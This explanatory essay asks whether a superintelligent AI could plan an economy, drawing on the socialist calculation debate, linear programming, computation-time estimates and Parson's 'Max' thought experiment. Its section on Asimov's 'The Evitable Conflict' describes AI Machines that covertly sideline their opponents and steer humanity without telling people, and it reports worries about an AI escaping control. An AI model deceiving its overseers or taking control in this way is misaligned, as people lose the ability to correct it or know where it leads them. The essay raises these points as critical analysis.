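# Could a superintelligent AI be trusted to govern an economy, and what would "properly programmed" have to mean?

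## The suggestion, and three ways an AI could govern an economy

Economic planning by artificial intelligence is the idea that a sufficiently capable AI, if properly programmed, would allocate an economy's resources better than markets or human officials do. The idea belongs to a century-old dispute about socialism, and it has come back as computers and AI systems have improved. An *AI planner* is the hypothetical system that would govern the economy. Many people who imagine one picture a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

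No economy has enough steel, land or working hours for every use people can think of, so it needs an *allocation system*, a procedure for deciding which resources go to which uses and which people. In a market, prices guide these decisions. A *market price* is the amount at which buyers and sellers agree to trade, and it changes with supply and demand. When frost destroys half the coffee crop, coffee becomes more expensive, so some drinkers switch to tea and growers elsewhere plant more, without being told to. In a *planned economy*, such as the Soviet Union's, a central authority decides what firms produce and where the output goes, or sets the prices at which they trade.

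Economists often judge an allocation by whether it is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Competitive markets reach such an outcome under strict conditions: everybody is well informed, no firm is large enough to dictate prices, and no trade has externalities. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it, such as factory soot that settles on the neighbours' washing. Real markets meet none of these conditions. Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard, because an economy in which one family owns nearly everything can meet it if any help for the others would take something from that family.

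A computer needs a more explicit standard. Its *objective function* is the formula that scores outcomes, and the system tries to maximize that score. *Alignment* is how closely what an AI system pursues matches what the people it serves want or would endorse. A planner can be excellent at raising its score and still be badly aligned if the formula leaves out something people care about.

### The case for an AI planner

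The case for an AI planner starts from the failures of both markets and central planning. Markets leave pollution unpriced and let dominant firms overcharge. Twentieth-century planners could not gather and process enough data to avoid shortages and waste. An AI planner would pursue chosen goals, as they did, but with computing power that no ministry ever had. In *Max*, a thought experiment about such a system, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2020) argues that its advantage over markets is that it could pursue the general welfare directly, whereas markets serve it, when they do, as a by-product of people pursuing their own ends. An AI could also charge for every externality and remove monopoly profits. Parson adds that large companies such as Amazon already coordinate huge operations by algorithm rather than through internal markets. Those algorithms serve the company's objectives, so an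 AI planner would need a different objective function.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange made the computational part of the argument in the 1930s. He proposed that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would start from any set of prices, raise the price of whatever runs short, lower the price of whatever piles up, and repeat. Suppose that at a price of 3, people want 120 tonnes of zinc and the mines supply 80. The planners raise the price to 5, but then people want 80 tonnes and the mines supply 120. The planners lower the price to 4, and supply and demand both come to 100 tonnes.

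In his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market", Lange thought even this procedure unnecessary. An economy's supplies and demands form a set of simultaneous equations, and their solution is the list of prices at which there are no shortages or surpluses. He wrote that an electronic computer would solve them "in less than a second". He then described the market as a "computing device of the pre-electronic age", in a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine*.

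The claim is about equations that have already been written. To write them, a planner must know what each household would buy and what each firm could make at prices that nobody has yet charged. Friedrich Hayek, one of the critics Lange was answering, had objected that planners could not gather this knowledge, and a faster computer does not supply it.

### The Machines

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) treats the suggestion more favorably than the economists who discussed it did. In the book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", four computers called the Machines direct the Earth's economy, one for each region. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow a human being to come to harm. Famine, unemployment and war have ended. The Machines have no police, and people follow their directions because the directions work.

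Then small things go wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and the mercury mines at Almadén have fallen behind. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks to have the Machines checked and learns that no human could do it. Engineers had used each artificial brain to design a more complicated one, through ten steps. Byerley asks a Machine about the steel surplus and gets the answer "The matter admits of no explanation." He finds members of an anti-Machine society at every trouble spot and concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit the system.

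Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, offers him another account. The Machines record each act of disobedience as data and correct for it in their next instructions, so the errors must be deliberate. Because the Machines work for everybody at once, the First Law has in practice become a rule against harming *humanity*. Losing the Machines would harm humanity most, so they are easing their opponents out of influential posts while hurting each one as little as possible. A plant manager loses his factory and finds a lesser job, and an engineer loses the canal. Calvin expects the Machines to go further. If people would be happier in a pastoral society, or one divided into castes, the Machines will take them there, preferably without telling them. Nobody can prevent it, since the Machines have "the absolute control of our economy". Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin says it may be wonderful.

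Asimov gives the planner nearly everything an advocate could ask for, including good will, and people still lose their say. The Machines end up following a rule that nobody wrote. It emerged when a law about individuals was applied to a job that concerned everybody, and it permits harm to individuals that the original wording forbade. Byerley has no way to check Calvin's account. A surplus of steel could result from a faulty Machine, a disobedient manager, or a Machine with its own plan, and Calvin concedes that she is guessing from long experience with robots. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what a real AI would do, but it shows how little people living under such a system could learn from a record of prosperity about where the system was taking them.

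The story also includes one doubt about the Machines' competence. A regional official describes buyers who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, and perhaps touching it with the tongue. They reliably sort it into about a dozen classes, but they cannot say what they are testing for, so nobody has data to give the Machine.

### Three objections

The political scientist James E. Hanley criticizes these same Machines in the Independent Institute's *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*. He argues that AI cannot solve the problem and gives three reasons.

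An AI planner would lack data on what people value. Somebody who buys a bottle of water for $2 on a hot day reveals that it is worth at least $2 to them that day. They may not know how much more it was worth, or what a second bottle would be worth, because the question has not come up. Private firms have the same limited data, so they guess, watch what sells and guess again. Hanley argues that an AI planner could copy the firms' guesses once, but after that it would be directing every exchange itself and would have no voluntary ones left to learn from.

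People would also tamper with the programming. Hanley remarks that Asimov skipped over how to program the Machines correctly, and that even programmers free of political pressure would have to settle questions with no neutral answer, such as whether the value of a life should vary with age, or whether suburbs waste land or give people what they want. Politicians would then add their own demands. For example, American manufacturers like to buy cheap imported steel, but American steelmakers lose from these imports and obtained a tariff that Hanley thinks did net economic harm. A Machine that maximised efficiency would not have imposed the tariff, so the steelmakers' allies in Congress would try to get the Machine changed. Hanley does not expect a dictatorship to do better, since dictators have ideologies and the managers of state firms want more resources.

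Finally, the machine's interests might diverge from human interests. Only a system that had escaped human control would be safe from tampering, and nothing guarantees that it would keep human wellbeing as its purpose. Hanley reports this as a concern of AI theorists and does not assess it.

The objection about data assumes that the AI replaces voluntary exchange, so it is much weaker if people keep trading freely. The steel tariff is a weaker example than it looks, because it arose in a market economy with no AI planner. It counts against planning only if a single program is easier to manipulate than a body of laws. That may well be true, since changing the objective function changes every decision at once. The essay's best point is the connection between tampering and escape. If people can correct a program, they can also corrupt it, and preventing changes to protect it from corruption would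 also preserve any mistakes it already contains.

The suggestion conflates three questions. The first is whether the AI could do the job, which means finding an allocation that scores well on its objective function and getting people to carry it out. The second is whether that function would express the right goal, and the third is whether anybody could know that it did. Lange's computer is relevant only to the first question. More intelligence helps an AI do the job, but does not by itself improve the goal. If a superintelligence were ordered to maximise steel output, making it more intelligent would produce more steel, whether or not steel was the right goal. Greater intelligence may also make it harder to know whether the goal is right, as it did for the engineers who could no longer understand their own Machines.

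### Unlimited computing, and three forms of control

Parson isolates the question about the job by assuming away most of the difficulty. His AI planner, Max, has unlimited computing power and bandwidth, and can perfectly optimise any well-specified objective function. He makes no such assumption about data, which he considers the weakest part of the scheme. Max need not be a superintelligence and remains under human control, so the thought experiment does not address the worry that an AI might escape that control.

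Parson also assumes that parts of ordinary life remain. People choose what to consume, partly because he thinks liberty requires it and partly because Max learns what they want from their free choices. Scarcity persists because computing does not create ore and some goods, such as high social status, are scarce by nature, so people still have limited budgets and goods in the shops still have prices. Some people still work, though perhaps far fewer than today. Firms still exist, under human or AI managers, and Max acts mostly on the dealings between firms and between firms and their customers.

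Parson's Quantity Max is an old-fashioned central planner with a perfect computer. It decides what each firm receives and must deliver, and when and where. Shoppers still choose among the goods on sale, and managers still run operations inside their factories. By assumption, its calculations are correct and every input arrives where it is needed for production.

Parson still rejects the arrangement because of the managers. They have discretion, since there would otherwise be little reason to have them. They also know things about their own plants that Max does not, and they are presumably not pure altruists. Economists call this an *agency problem*, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and information that the other lacks. For example, a manager with a quota of 10,000 coats might find a way to make them from less cloth, keep the method secret and sell the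 leftover cloth on the side. Others will let quality slip, mistreat their workers or pour waste into the river. Max could issue stricter orders, but each one would leave less room for the judgement that human managers were there to provide. More computing does not solve this, because managers would still have their own interests and be able to hide information from Max.

Price Max instead sets all prices in commerce, including wages, and must suppress black markets to enforce them. Firms decide what to buy and how to produce, workers decide which jobs to take at the wages on offer, and consumers choose as before. The manager who saves cloth now profits from it openly and has a reason to look for further savings. Parson expects agency problems to shrink but not vanish, so long as firms keep enough of what they earn. Lange overlooked that condition. His planners set the prices of inputs other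 than labour, ordered managers to minimise average cost, and then taxed away the firm's entire surplus, so managers had little reason to try.

Price Max's weakness is that it repeats what markets already do. To price a roll of cloth, it must find out each mill's costs, what else the mills could make, and how badly each buyer wants the cloth. Buyers and sellers reveal most of this when they bargain. If Price Max succeeds, its price will usually be close to the one they would have reached without it. Parson compares this to the achievement of a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

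He therefore prefers Pigovian Max, a version that starts from market prices and corrects them. A *Pigovian* tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm that a transaction does to outsiders, and a Pigovian subsidy is a payment equal to the benefit. Under Pigovian Max, people decide what to make, what to buy and what prices to charge. Parson provisionally leaves wages to bargaining as well. The AI sets only the taxes and subsidies, which would look to a customer like a sales tax that varies from good to good and is sometimes negative. It would tax fossil fuels and toxic chemicals heavily and subsidize health services and the spread of knowledge.

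Pigovian Max would also take away *rents*, the profits a firm earns from market power beyond a normal return on its capital. A water company has no competitor because a second network of pipes would be wasteful, so Max would leave the company in place and take the excess profit. Patents are a harder case because the law grants inventors a monopoly as a reward. A planner that confiscated the reward would have to pay for invention in some other way, such as with prizes.

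People still trade voluntarily under this arrangement, and their trades still generate prices, which answers much of Hanley's objection about data. But Max still has to put figures on harms that nobody trades. Traders who know that an adjustment is coming may bargain less carefully or try to game it. When buyers do not know what they are buying, the agreed price is a poor guide, so Max has to investigate the transaction after all.

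### One transaction with a pollution charge

A made-up example shows how the adjustment works. A chemical plant can make a drum of solvent for $60, but making it pollutes a river and costs people downstream $25. A furniture maker who values the drum at $100 agrees to pay $80, so buyer and seller each gain $20. Their combined gain of $40 exceeds the $25 harm, which leaves society $15 better off, so the sale is worth making. In an unregulated market, nothing prevents a print shop that values a drum at $78 from also buying one, perhaps for $69. The buyer and seller would gain $18 between them, but people downstream would lose $25, leaving society $7 worse off.

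Pigovian Max adds a charge of $25 a drum. The print shop and the works would gain only $18 between them from trading, which is less than the charge, so they do not trade. The furniture maker can still buy, but only if the works lowers its price, since $80 plus $25 is more than the drum is worth to the furniture maker. If the works accepts $67.50, the furniture maker pays $92.50 in all and each side gains $7.50. The example shows why Parson wants both parties to see the adjustment before they commit. A buyer who looked only at the old price and the new charge would turn down a worthwhile deal.

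The charge also changes how the works makes solvent. Suppose a filter costing $10 a drum cuts the harm from $25 to $5 a drum, and the charge falls to match. The works would then spend $10 a drum on the filter to save $20 in charges, whereas without a charge it would have no reason to fit one.

| Sale (dollars per drum) | Worth to buyer | Cost to seller | Harm downstream | Joint gain of buyer and seller, before any charge | Gain to society |
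|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker, no filter | 100 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Print shop, no filter | 78 | 60 | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Furniture maker, filter | 100 | 70 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Print shop, filter | 78 | 70 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

With the filter in place, both sales are worth making. Max needed to know the size of the harm with and without the filter, not the works' costs or what either customer was willing to pay. The outcome depends on those two figures. If Max had estimated the harm at $10 without the filter and $2 with it, the works would have had to spend $10 to save $8, and would not have bought the filter. The print shop would have bought its drum, and society would have lost $7 on the sale. Every trader would have acted sensibly, every market would have cleared, and the mistake would not have shown in the prices.

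Part of the difference between $25 and $10 is a question of chemistry. The rest is a judgement about what clean water is worth, which is part of choosing the goal. The charge goes to the treasury, so the people downstream are not compensated for the remaining harm unless the government gives them some of the revenue.

### How much a planner can do with prices alone

Pigovian Max resembles a tax office in form, but its power depends on how finely it may distinguish between transactions. If a single charge applies to every drum of solvent, the planner only needs to understand solvent. Parson also considers a version that sets a separate adjustment for each buyer and seller. That version would try to learn the $60 and the $100 too, and could then take most of the remaining gain as tax without stopping the sale, or charge poor customers less and rich ones more. Parson counts both as possible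 benefits, since ordinary taxes discourage some worthwhile trades and this one would not. The drawback is that Max again needs the private facts that the simpler version could do without.

Parson also sees how easily the idea of an externality stretches. Max might count employees' misery as an externality and charge their manager what Parson calls an "unhappy worker tax". Somebody will then propose charges for secret vices, for grumpiness, or for a religion that the majority dislikes. A planner that can price a person's labour and everything they buy hardly needs to give orders. Parson takes this as a reason to worry about who writes the objective function. The claim that people still make their own decisions under Pigovian Max also needs care, because the planner could raise prices until people could afford only one choice.

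### If AIs manage the firms as well

The case against Quantity Max rests largely on human managers, whom a superintelligence might replace. How much of the case would still hold depends on whose AI replaces them. If the planner itself runs each firm, there is no manager with separate interests to hide information from it, and a saving in cloth shows up at once in the next plan. A smaller agency problem remains, because workers have their own knowledge of how hard a task is and how much effort they are putting in. If each firm has a separate AI, the conflict of interest between planner and manager returns. Parson notes that such an AI might serve the firm's shareholders or workforce, or might disagree with Max about what social welfare is. Max would see only part of what went on inside the firm, and would be bargaining with something closer to its equal than any human manager is.

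Several objections do not depend on managers. Households would still know things about their own wants that no sensor records. Quotas might still require compelled labour, and Parson regards the loss of liberty as a separate reason to reject Quantity Max. A town that depended on its steelworks would still have voters and a representative willing to trade votes for a change in the program.

AI management probably makes it harder for anybody to know whether the planner's goal is right. A human manager who can hide cloth from the planner can also notice that the coats are useless and tell somebody outside the system.

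## How a plan is calculated, and why the answer depends on the goal

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to calculate the best production plan for a given goal. His method, *linear programming*, requires the planner to list the available resources, the processes that turn resources into products, and the constraints, which are limits that no plan may exceed. The planner also supplies an objective function, which scores each plan, in this case by a weighted sum of the quantities produced. "Linear" means that everything grows in proportion, so twice as much bread takes twice the inputs and adds twice as much to the score.

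### Bread and medicine

Imagine an economy that makes two products from two resources. A unit of bread takes 1 unit of labour and 2 of energy. A unit of medicine takes 2 of labour and 1 of energy. There are 100 units of labour and 110 of energy. If *b* is the amount of bread and *m* the amount of medicine, a plan is possible only if

labour: b + 2m ≤ 100

energy: 2b + m ≤ 110

Suppose first that bread and medicine count equally, so the score is b + m. In a linear problem, at least one best plan lies at a corner, where two limits meet, and this problem has four corners. Making nothing scores 0. Making only bread uses up the energy at 55 units, and making only medicine uses up the labour at 50. Using up both resources gives 40 bread and 30 medicine, which scores 70 and is the best plan.

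The *shadow price* of a resource is how much the best achievable score would rise with one more unit of it. With 101 units of labour, the best plan becomes 39⅔ bread and 30⅔ medicine, for a score of 70⅓. The shadow price of labour is therefore 1/3, and the same test gives 1/3 for energy. The calculation produces these prices without anyone buying or selling anything.

If a unit of medicine instead counts three times as much as a unit of bread, the plan of 40 bread and 30 medicine scores 130, but 50 medicine and no bread scores 150, so the planner makes only medicine. This uses all the labour but leaves 60 units of energy unused. An extra unit of labour would make half a unit of medicine, worth 1.5, and an extra unit of energy would add nothing, so their shadow prices are 1.5 and 0. The workforce, power stations and recipes are the same as before, so the new plan and prices result only from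 the change in goal.

Kantorovich avoided choosing weights by having the planners fix the proportions in which they want the goods, then make as many complete sets as possible. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), describes this method as clever but not satisfactory. If a set is one unit each of bread and medicine, labour runs out at 33⅓ sets. But somebody still has to choose the proportions, and that choice is also a goal.

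| Goal | Bread | Medicine | Shadow price of labour | Shadow price of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and medicine count equally | 40 | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Medicine counts three times as much | 0 | 50 | 1.5 | 0 |
| As many one-to-one sets as possible | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 1/3 | 0 |

The best plan changes only at certain weights, and then abruptly. Forty bread and 30 medicine remains the best plan for any weight on medicine between 1/2 and 2. A planner who uses 1.5 when the right weight is 1 still chooses the best plan, but using 2.1 when the right weight is 1.9 means producing no bread. A more realistic objective function would reflect that people want the first loaf far more than the fortieth, which would make the plan change more gradually. But the planner would then have to specify how quickly the value of an extra loaf falls, which is another judgement.

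The goal also determines which production methods are efficient. Suppose an engineer finds a second way to make a unit of medicine, using 1.5 units of labour and 2 of energy. When the products count equally, these inputs are worth 3.5 × 1/3, or about 1.17, which is more than the medicine they make, so the planner doesn't use the new method. When medicine counts three times as much, the inputs are worth 2.25 and the medicine 3. The planner then uses the new method alongside the old one, and medicine output rises from 50 units to 62. *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi's reply to his critics, makes the general point that unless one technique uses less of every input than its rivals, nobody can tell which is most efficient without first valuing the inputs.

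Constraints can also cover pollution. If each unit of bread gives off a unit of smoke and the law allows 35 units of smoke, the equal-weights plan becomes 35 bread and 32.5 medicine. Allowing one more unit of smoke would add one unit of bread and remove half a unit of medicine, so the shadow price of the smoke limit is 1/2. A charge of that size on each unit of smoke would have the same effect as the limit. Unlike the solvent charge under Pigovian Max, this charge measures the production lost because of the limit. It equals the harm from the smoke only if the limit is set at the right level.

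### A fully automated economy

With the right prices, a baker only has to compare what bread is worth with what its inputs are worth, and does not need to see the whole plan. This raises the question of whether an economy run by AI would be one big plan or many competing agents. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) addresses this question by restating Kantorovich's theorem for an economy in which humans consume but take no part in production or management.

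His model has a list of goods and a list of processes. Process k runs at a rate zₖ. At a rate of one, it uses an amount Inₖᵢ of good i and makes an amount Outₖᵢ. Nature supplies an endowment of some goods, such as land. The net output of good i is then

xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ (Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)

and a plan is feasible if no xᵢ is negative, since industry cannot use more of a good than there is. When xᵢ is zero, industry uses up all of the good and none reaches the shops. McAllester calls such a good *internal*, and his example is an engine that goes into a car. Consumers receive what is left of everything else, at prices that clear the market. The objective is total consumption with each good weighted by its market price. That gives rich buyers more say than poor ones, a problem he acknowledges and puts aside.

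Internal goods have no market price, so the theorem uses shadow prices for them. A plan is optimal exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a process in use made a profit at those prices, running it faster would raise the score, and if it made a loss, running it slower would. Starting an idle process that could make a profit would also raise the score. When none of these conditions holds, no small change to the plan helps.

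The bread-and-medicine plans pass the test if "labour" now means robot time. With equal weights, each product is worth 1, the same as its inputs. When medicine is worth 3, each unit of it uses two units of robot time worth 1.5 each, so it breaks even. Bread is worth 1 but would need inputs worth 1.5, so the bakery stays shut.

McAllester concludes that central optimisation of this kind is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents. The equivalence holds at the optimum, where an agent in charge of a single process would have no reason to change anything, so one planner and a thousand competitors could settle on the same plan. The theorem does not show that the competitors would reach it, or how anybody would find the shadow prices along the way. It does suggest that breaking an AI planner into competing AIs would not by itself give the economy a better goal, because both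 arrangements serve whatever consumers' prices reward.

McAllester acknowledges two limits. His optimality is *first-order*, which means that he tests only small changes to the current plan, so a plan can pass and still be far worse than a very different one. The test can also miss goods that nobody sells yet. If all engines go into cars, the model gives engines a market price of zero and doesn't account for boat builders who would pay well for one.

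Prices also move as output changes, so the system would have to measure them again after each adjustment. Suppose 40 loaves sell at 1 each but 60 loaves sell only at 0.5. Consumption weighted by price then falls from 40 to 30 when people get more bread. A system that maximized this total would keep bread scarce, as a monopolist does. McAllester's condition avoids this problem because it holds prices fixed while judging each small step. He leaves open how to design a procedure that moves a real economy towards the optimum, through periods of profit and loss, without departing from the goal.

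### Set-up costs

His model is also static and linear. Linearity requires the ten-thousandth unit of a product to cost the same as the first. Shalizi points out that this is often false, if only because so many activities have a fixed cost. A scheduled flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway whether it carries three passengers or two hundred. Mathematicians call such a problem *nonconvex*, meaning that a compromise halfway between two workable plans may not be workable. Halfway between running one flight and running none, for example, is half a flight, which is impossible.

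A set-up cost is enough to make the theorem fail. If the weights are equal again and the medicine factory needs 30 units of labour before it can make anything, the best plan is 50 bread and 10 medicine, for a score of 60. Closing the factory would leave 55 bread, for a score of 55. But at the shadow prices of 1/3, the factory earns 10 from its medicine and spends 10 on running costs and another 10 on the set-up. It loses 10, so an agent that ran it for profit would close it. Labour would then be plentiful and its shadow price would fall to 0, while that of energy would rise to 1/2. Medicine would look profitable at those prices, so the agent would reopen the factory. No set of prices makes the best plan stable here, but a central planner could keep the factory open.

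The central planner has a different problem, finding the best plan in the first place. With 30 such works, each either open or closed, there are more than a billion combinations, and with 300 there are more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shalizi notes that no general-purpose method solves nonconvex problems quickly. Some have structure that makes them easier to solve, and airlines produce workable timetables without proving that they are the best possible. Fixed costs also undermine the theorems that competitive markets are efficient, so they are not a reason to prefer markets in general. But because of them, even a very capable AI might have to settle for a good plan that it can't show is the best.

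### A thousand years on a desktop

Even without fixed costs, the problem is large. Shalizi uses economist Alec Nove's estimate that the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983, counting each size of brown shoe separately. A plan must also distinguish places, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. Shalizi assumes a thousand places, a number he considers very conservative, so the plan must set 12 billion quantities.

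For the best methods he knew of, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/h)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and h is the error that the planner will tolerate. If m grows along with n, the work grows roughly as n to the power 3.5. Good commercial software in 2012 solved problems with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously calls it one second. A thousand times as many variables then takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

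The tolerance h enters the formula only through its logarithm, so letting the error grow from 1% to 10% only halves the time. But the formula covers every linear problem, including the hardest, and real economies have structure that can make the calculation faster. Most products use only a few inputs, so the table of inputs is *sparse*, or mostly zeros. A planner would also start from the previous plan rather than from scratch.

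Some of Shalizi's critics thought that sparseness solved the problem. They cited Paul Cockshott, an advocate of computerised planning, whose method can find the inputs for a list of products in time that grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Shalizi replied that this method only adds up the inputs for a plan that has already been chosen. In the small economy, it would calculate that 40 bread and 30 medicine require 100 labour and 110 energy. Somebody must first have chosen those quantities of bread and medicine, and one recipe for each.

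Faster hardware helps more. A commenter on Shalizi's essay pointed out that a supercomputer fifty thousand times as fast as a desktop would need about a week, not a thousand years. By 2023, supercomputers had reached a quintillion operations a second and, by the same arithmetic, would need about an hour. But a supercomputer is fast because thousands of processors work at once. To keep them all busy, the planner must divide the economy into parts that barely affect one another, and Shalizi says that finding such a division is itself a hard problem. Industries affect one another, for example, because they all compete for the same labour.

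If the planner ignores the weaker connections, each processor can plan its own part. Shalizi observes that each processor then resembles a firm, and the mismatches between processors resemble the disorder of a market. Letting the processors trade removes the worst mismatches. He cites Rob Axtell's work showing that trade between pairs can approach an equilibrium in a time that grows only as n², faster than any centralised method he knew of.

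The level of detail matters as much as the hardware. If the plan distinguished a million combinations of place and date for each product, rather than a thousand places, the hour-long calculation would take about three million years. A planner with finite computing power therefore has to decide which differences between goods to ignore, and that decision matters to people who need, for example, an unusual shoe size.

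Setting prices instead of quantities would not save the planner work, because as far as anyone knew when Shalizi wrote, calculating the best prices is as hard as calculating the best plan. This objection applies to Parson's Price Max but not to Pigovian Max, because Shalizi exempts interventions in existing markets from his argument.

### 480 trillion equations

A much larger number appears in popular arguments against AI planning. Valentin Boboc, an economist at the British free-market think tank the Institute of Economic Affairs, reports that distributing 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take the world's leading supercomputers 10.5 quintillion years. Even if they became ten billion times faster, they would need about a billion years.

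The figure comes from *Central Planning's Computation Problem* (Engelhardt, 2013). Engelhardt leaves out production and assumes that the computer already knows how much everybody enjoys every good. The computer only has to distribute a fixed stock of goods so that total enjoyment is as large as possible. This takes one equation for each person and good, and 80,000 goods multiplied by six billion people gives 480 trillion equations. He assumes that the computer uses Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations exactly, in which ten times as many equations take a thousand times as long.

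*Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (Cottrell, 2021) gives a better method, which starts with equal shares and improves them. Suppose Ann and Ben have five apples each. Ann values one more apple at 5 and Ben at 1, and each extra apple is worth 1 less to its owner than the one before. Moving two apples from Ben to Ann brings both values to 3, and no further move helps. Cottrell's program did this for 10,000 goods and 10,000 people in three or four rounds, which took about a minute on one processor core. He estimated that a supercomputer would take about five minutes to solve Engelhardt's largest case.

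Cottrell treated each good separately, so his program could not represent that a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) concede that the original method was inefficient and then put these interactions back. The 2013 problem now takes about eight minutes on the 2013 machines. They then enlarge it to 373 million goods, the number on sale at Amazon, and 8.2 billion consumers and businesses, and report that it would take 108,529 years on a computer that performs a quintillion operations a second.

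That figure is hard to accept. The method of counting operations that gives eight minutes for the smaller problem gives about 108 years for the larger one, a thousandth of the published time. More importantly, Cwik and Engelhardt let every good affect how much each person values every other good, so the program must check whether owning a garden hose changes what somebody would give for each of 373 million other things. If each good interacted with a hundred others, one round of the same calculation would take about 15 minutes, though storing all those preferences would be very difficult.

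| Estimate | What the computer works out | Exact answer? | Allows for links between all goods? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalizi | Production of 12 million goods in 1,000 places | No | Yes | 1,000 years on a 2012 desktop |
| Engelhardt | Sharing 80,000 goods among 6 billion people | Yes | Yes | 10.5 quintillion years on the top 500 supercomputers of 2013 |
| Cottrell | The same | No | No | 5 minutes on a supercomputer |
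| Cwik and Engelhardt | Sharing 373 million goods among 8.2 billion users | No | Yes | 108,529 years as published, about 108 by their own count for the smaller problem |

Boboc repeats the 2013 figure without the revision that its author helped to write. Few planners have also proposed to solve the problem the figure is based on. Cottrell notes that almost all socialist theorists leave the distribution of consumer goods to some kind of market, and he says it is absurd to think planners could know everybody's preferences. Markets don't solve the problem either, since nothing in a market maximises total enjoyment. Shalizi's estimate is more serious because it concerns production and already allows for approximation.

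### A simulated contest

If the calculations are manageable, the next question is whether a computed plan would beat a market. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares the two in a simulation of artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. In the planned version, a planner observes demand with an error of about 3%, calculates how much each sector must produce to meet it, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market version, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A third version, the "meta-market", adds stronger price smoothing and more protection against shortages.

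A separate part of the program scores each result on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. It repeats the scoring with 25 sets of weights, which is sensible because people disagree about the goal.

The planner outperformed both the market and the meta-market in every test. Its average loss in ten economies was 0.102, against 0.307 for the market and 0.268 for the meta-market, and five further economies gave nearly the same result. It beat the meta-market under every set of weights. A search for conditions that would reverse the ranking found none, though it came close in one economy with tight supplies. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market.

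Fernández Salguero then explains why these results do not show that planning is better. The program assigns the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random and allows no new firms to enter. In a typical economy, 61 sectors have no firm, so the market starts with about two-fifths of its sectors empty. The planner knows which inputs each sector needs and has access to local information that real planners would struggle to collect. It also has a rule that raises essential supplies towards 94% of demand when capacity allows, while the market has no similar rule. The program sets the planner's violations of rights to zero in advance, so they cannot count against it under any choice of weights.

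The accounting is also uneven, because the scoring treats all of the planner's output as available to households, including goods that other industries will use up, such as flour for the bakeries. The five further economies came mostly from the same templates as the first ten. Fernández Salguero offers the program as a prototype for fairer tests, which would give both sides the same technology, include new firms, and use data from real economies.

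The simulation also skips the hardest computing problem, which is choosing between recipes and searching for the plan with the lowest loss. Its planner only adds up the inputs needed for a given list of demands, the step that Shalizi called easy. It solves a network of 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

### What more computing power settles

Given accurate data and a fixed goal, more computing power produces a better and more detailed plan. The evidence suggests that a planner with today's largest machines could plan a national economy in useful detail, if it could divide up the work and would accept a good plan instead of the best one. A superintelligence might find better ways to divide the work. Reliable methods exist for solving the linear problem, and Shalizi describes its difficulty as one of "complexity, not computability". *The Incompleteness of Central Planning* argues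 that planning runs into questions no computer can answer at any speed, but that cannot be true of the linear problem.

The data are another matter. Factory managers may lie about what they can produce, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for that.

The weights would stop mattering if the economy could supply everything people wanted. If people wanted only 30 bread and 20 medicine, the small economy could supply both and have 30 units of each resource to spare. Every shadow price would be zero, and any sensible goal would give the same plan. Shalizi sees no contradiction in a whole economy like this, if automation went far enough and people's wants had a limit. It still could not supply everyone with the goods that Parson considers scarce by nature, such as high social status.

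Until then, somebody has to supply the weights. A plan for 12 million products in a thousand places needs 12 billion weights, and a person setting one every second, nonstop, would take about 380 years. An AI could set them in moments, but it would need a rule for choosing them, and linear programming does not provide one.

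## What the AI would need to know, and why people might misreport it

The planner of the bread-and-medicine economy knew how much labour and energy it had, what each product took to make, and how much each one counted. A real planner has to find these things out. Two Austrian economists, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, argued that it could not, and people often treat their arguments as one. Mises held that planners would have no prices for comparing methods of production, while Hayek held that they would not have the facts. Better calculation answers most of Mises's argument but much less of Hayek's.

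### Mises and the railway

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a state that owns all the *capital goods*, the mines, machines, materials and buildings used to make other things, and gives each citizen coupons for consumer goods. Citizens could trade what they received. A teetotaller could swap his beer for something else, and if one cigar fetched five cigarettes, the planners would learn something about what people wanted. But capital goods would have only one owner, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices.

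Mises illustrated the consequence with a railway. A new line makes it cheaper to move some goods, but building it takes labour, iron, coal and machines. In a market economy, the builder can compare the savings and the costs in money. Mises's planners have hours of labour and tonnes of iron, but no common unit for adding them up. They can order the railway, but even after the trains are running, they cannot calculate whether the same resources would have done more good elsewhere.

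He conceded that planners could manage in an economy where nothing ever changed, by repeating what the market had done before them. He also conceded that they might work out what a resource was worth by asking which wants would go unmet without it, but he denied that they could turn the answer into a money price.

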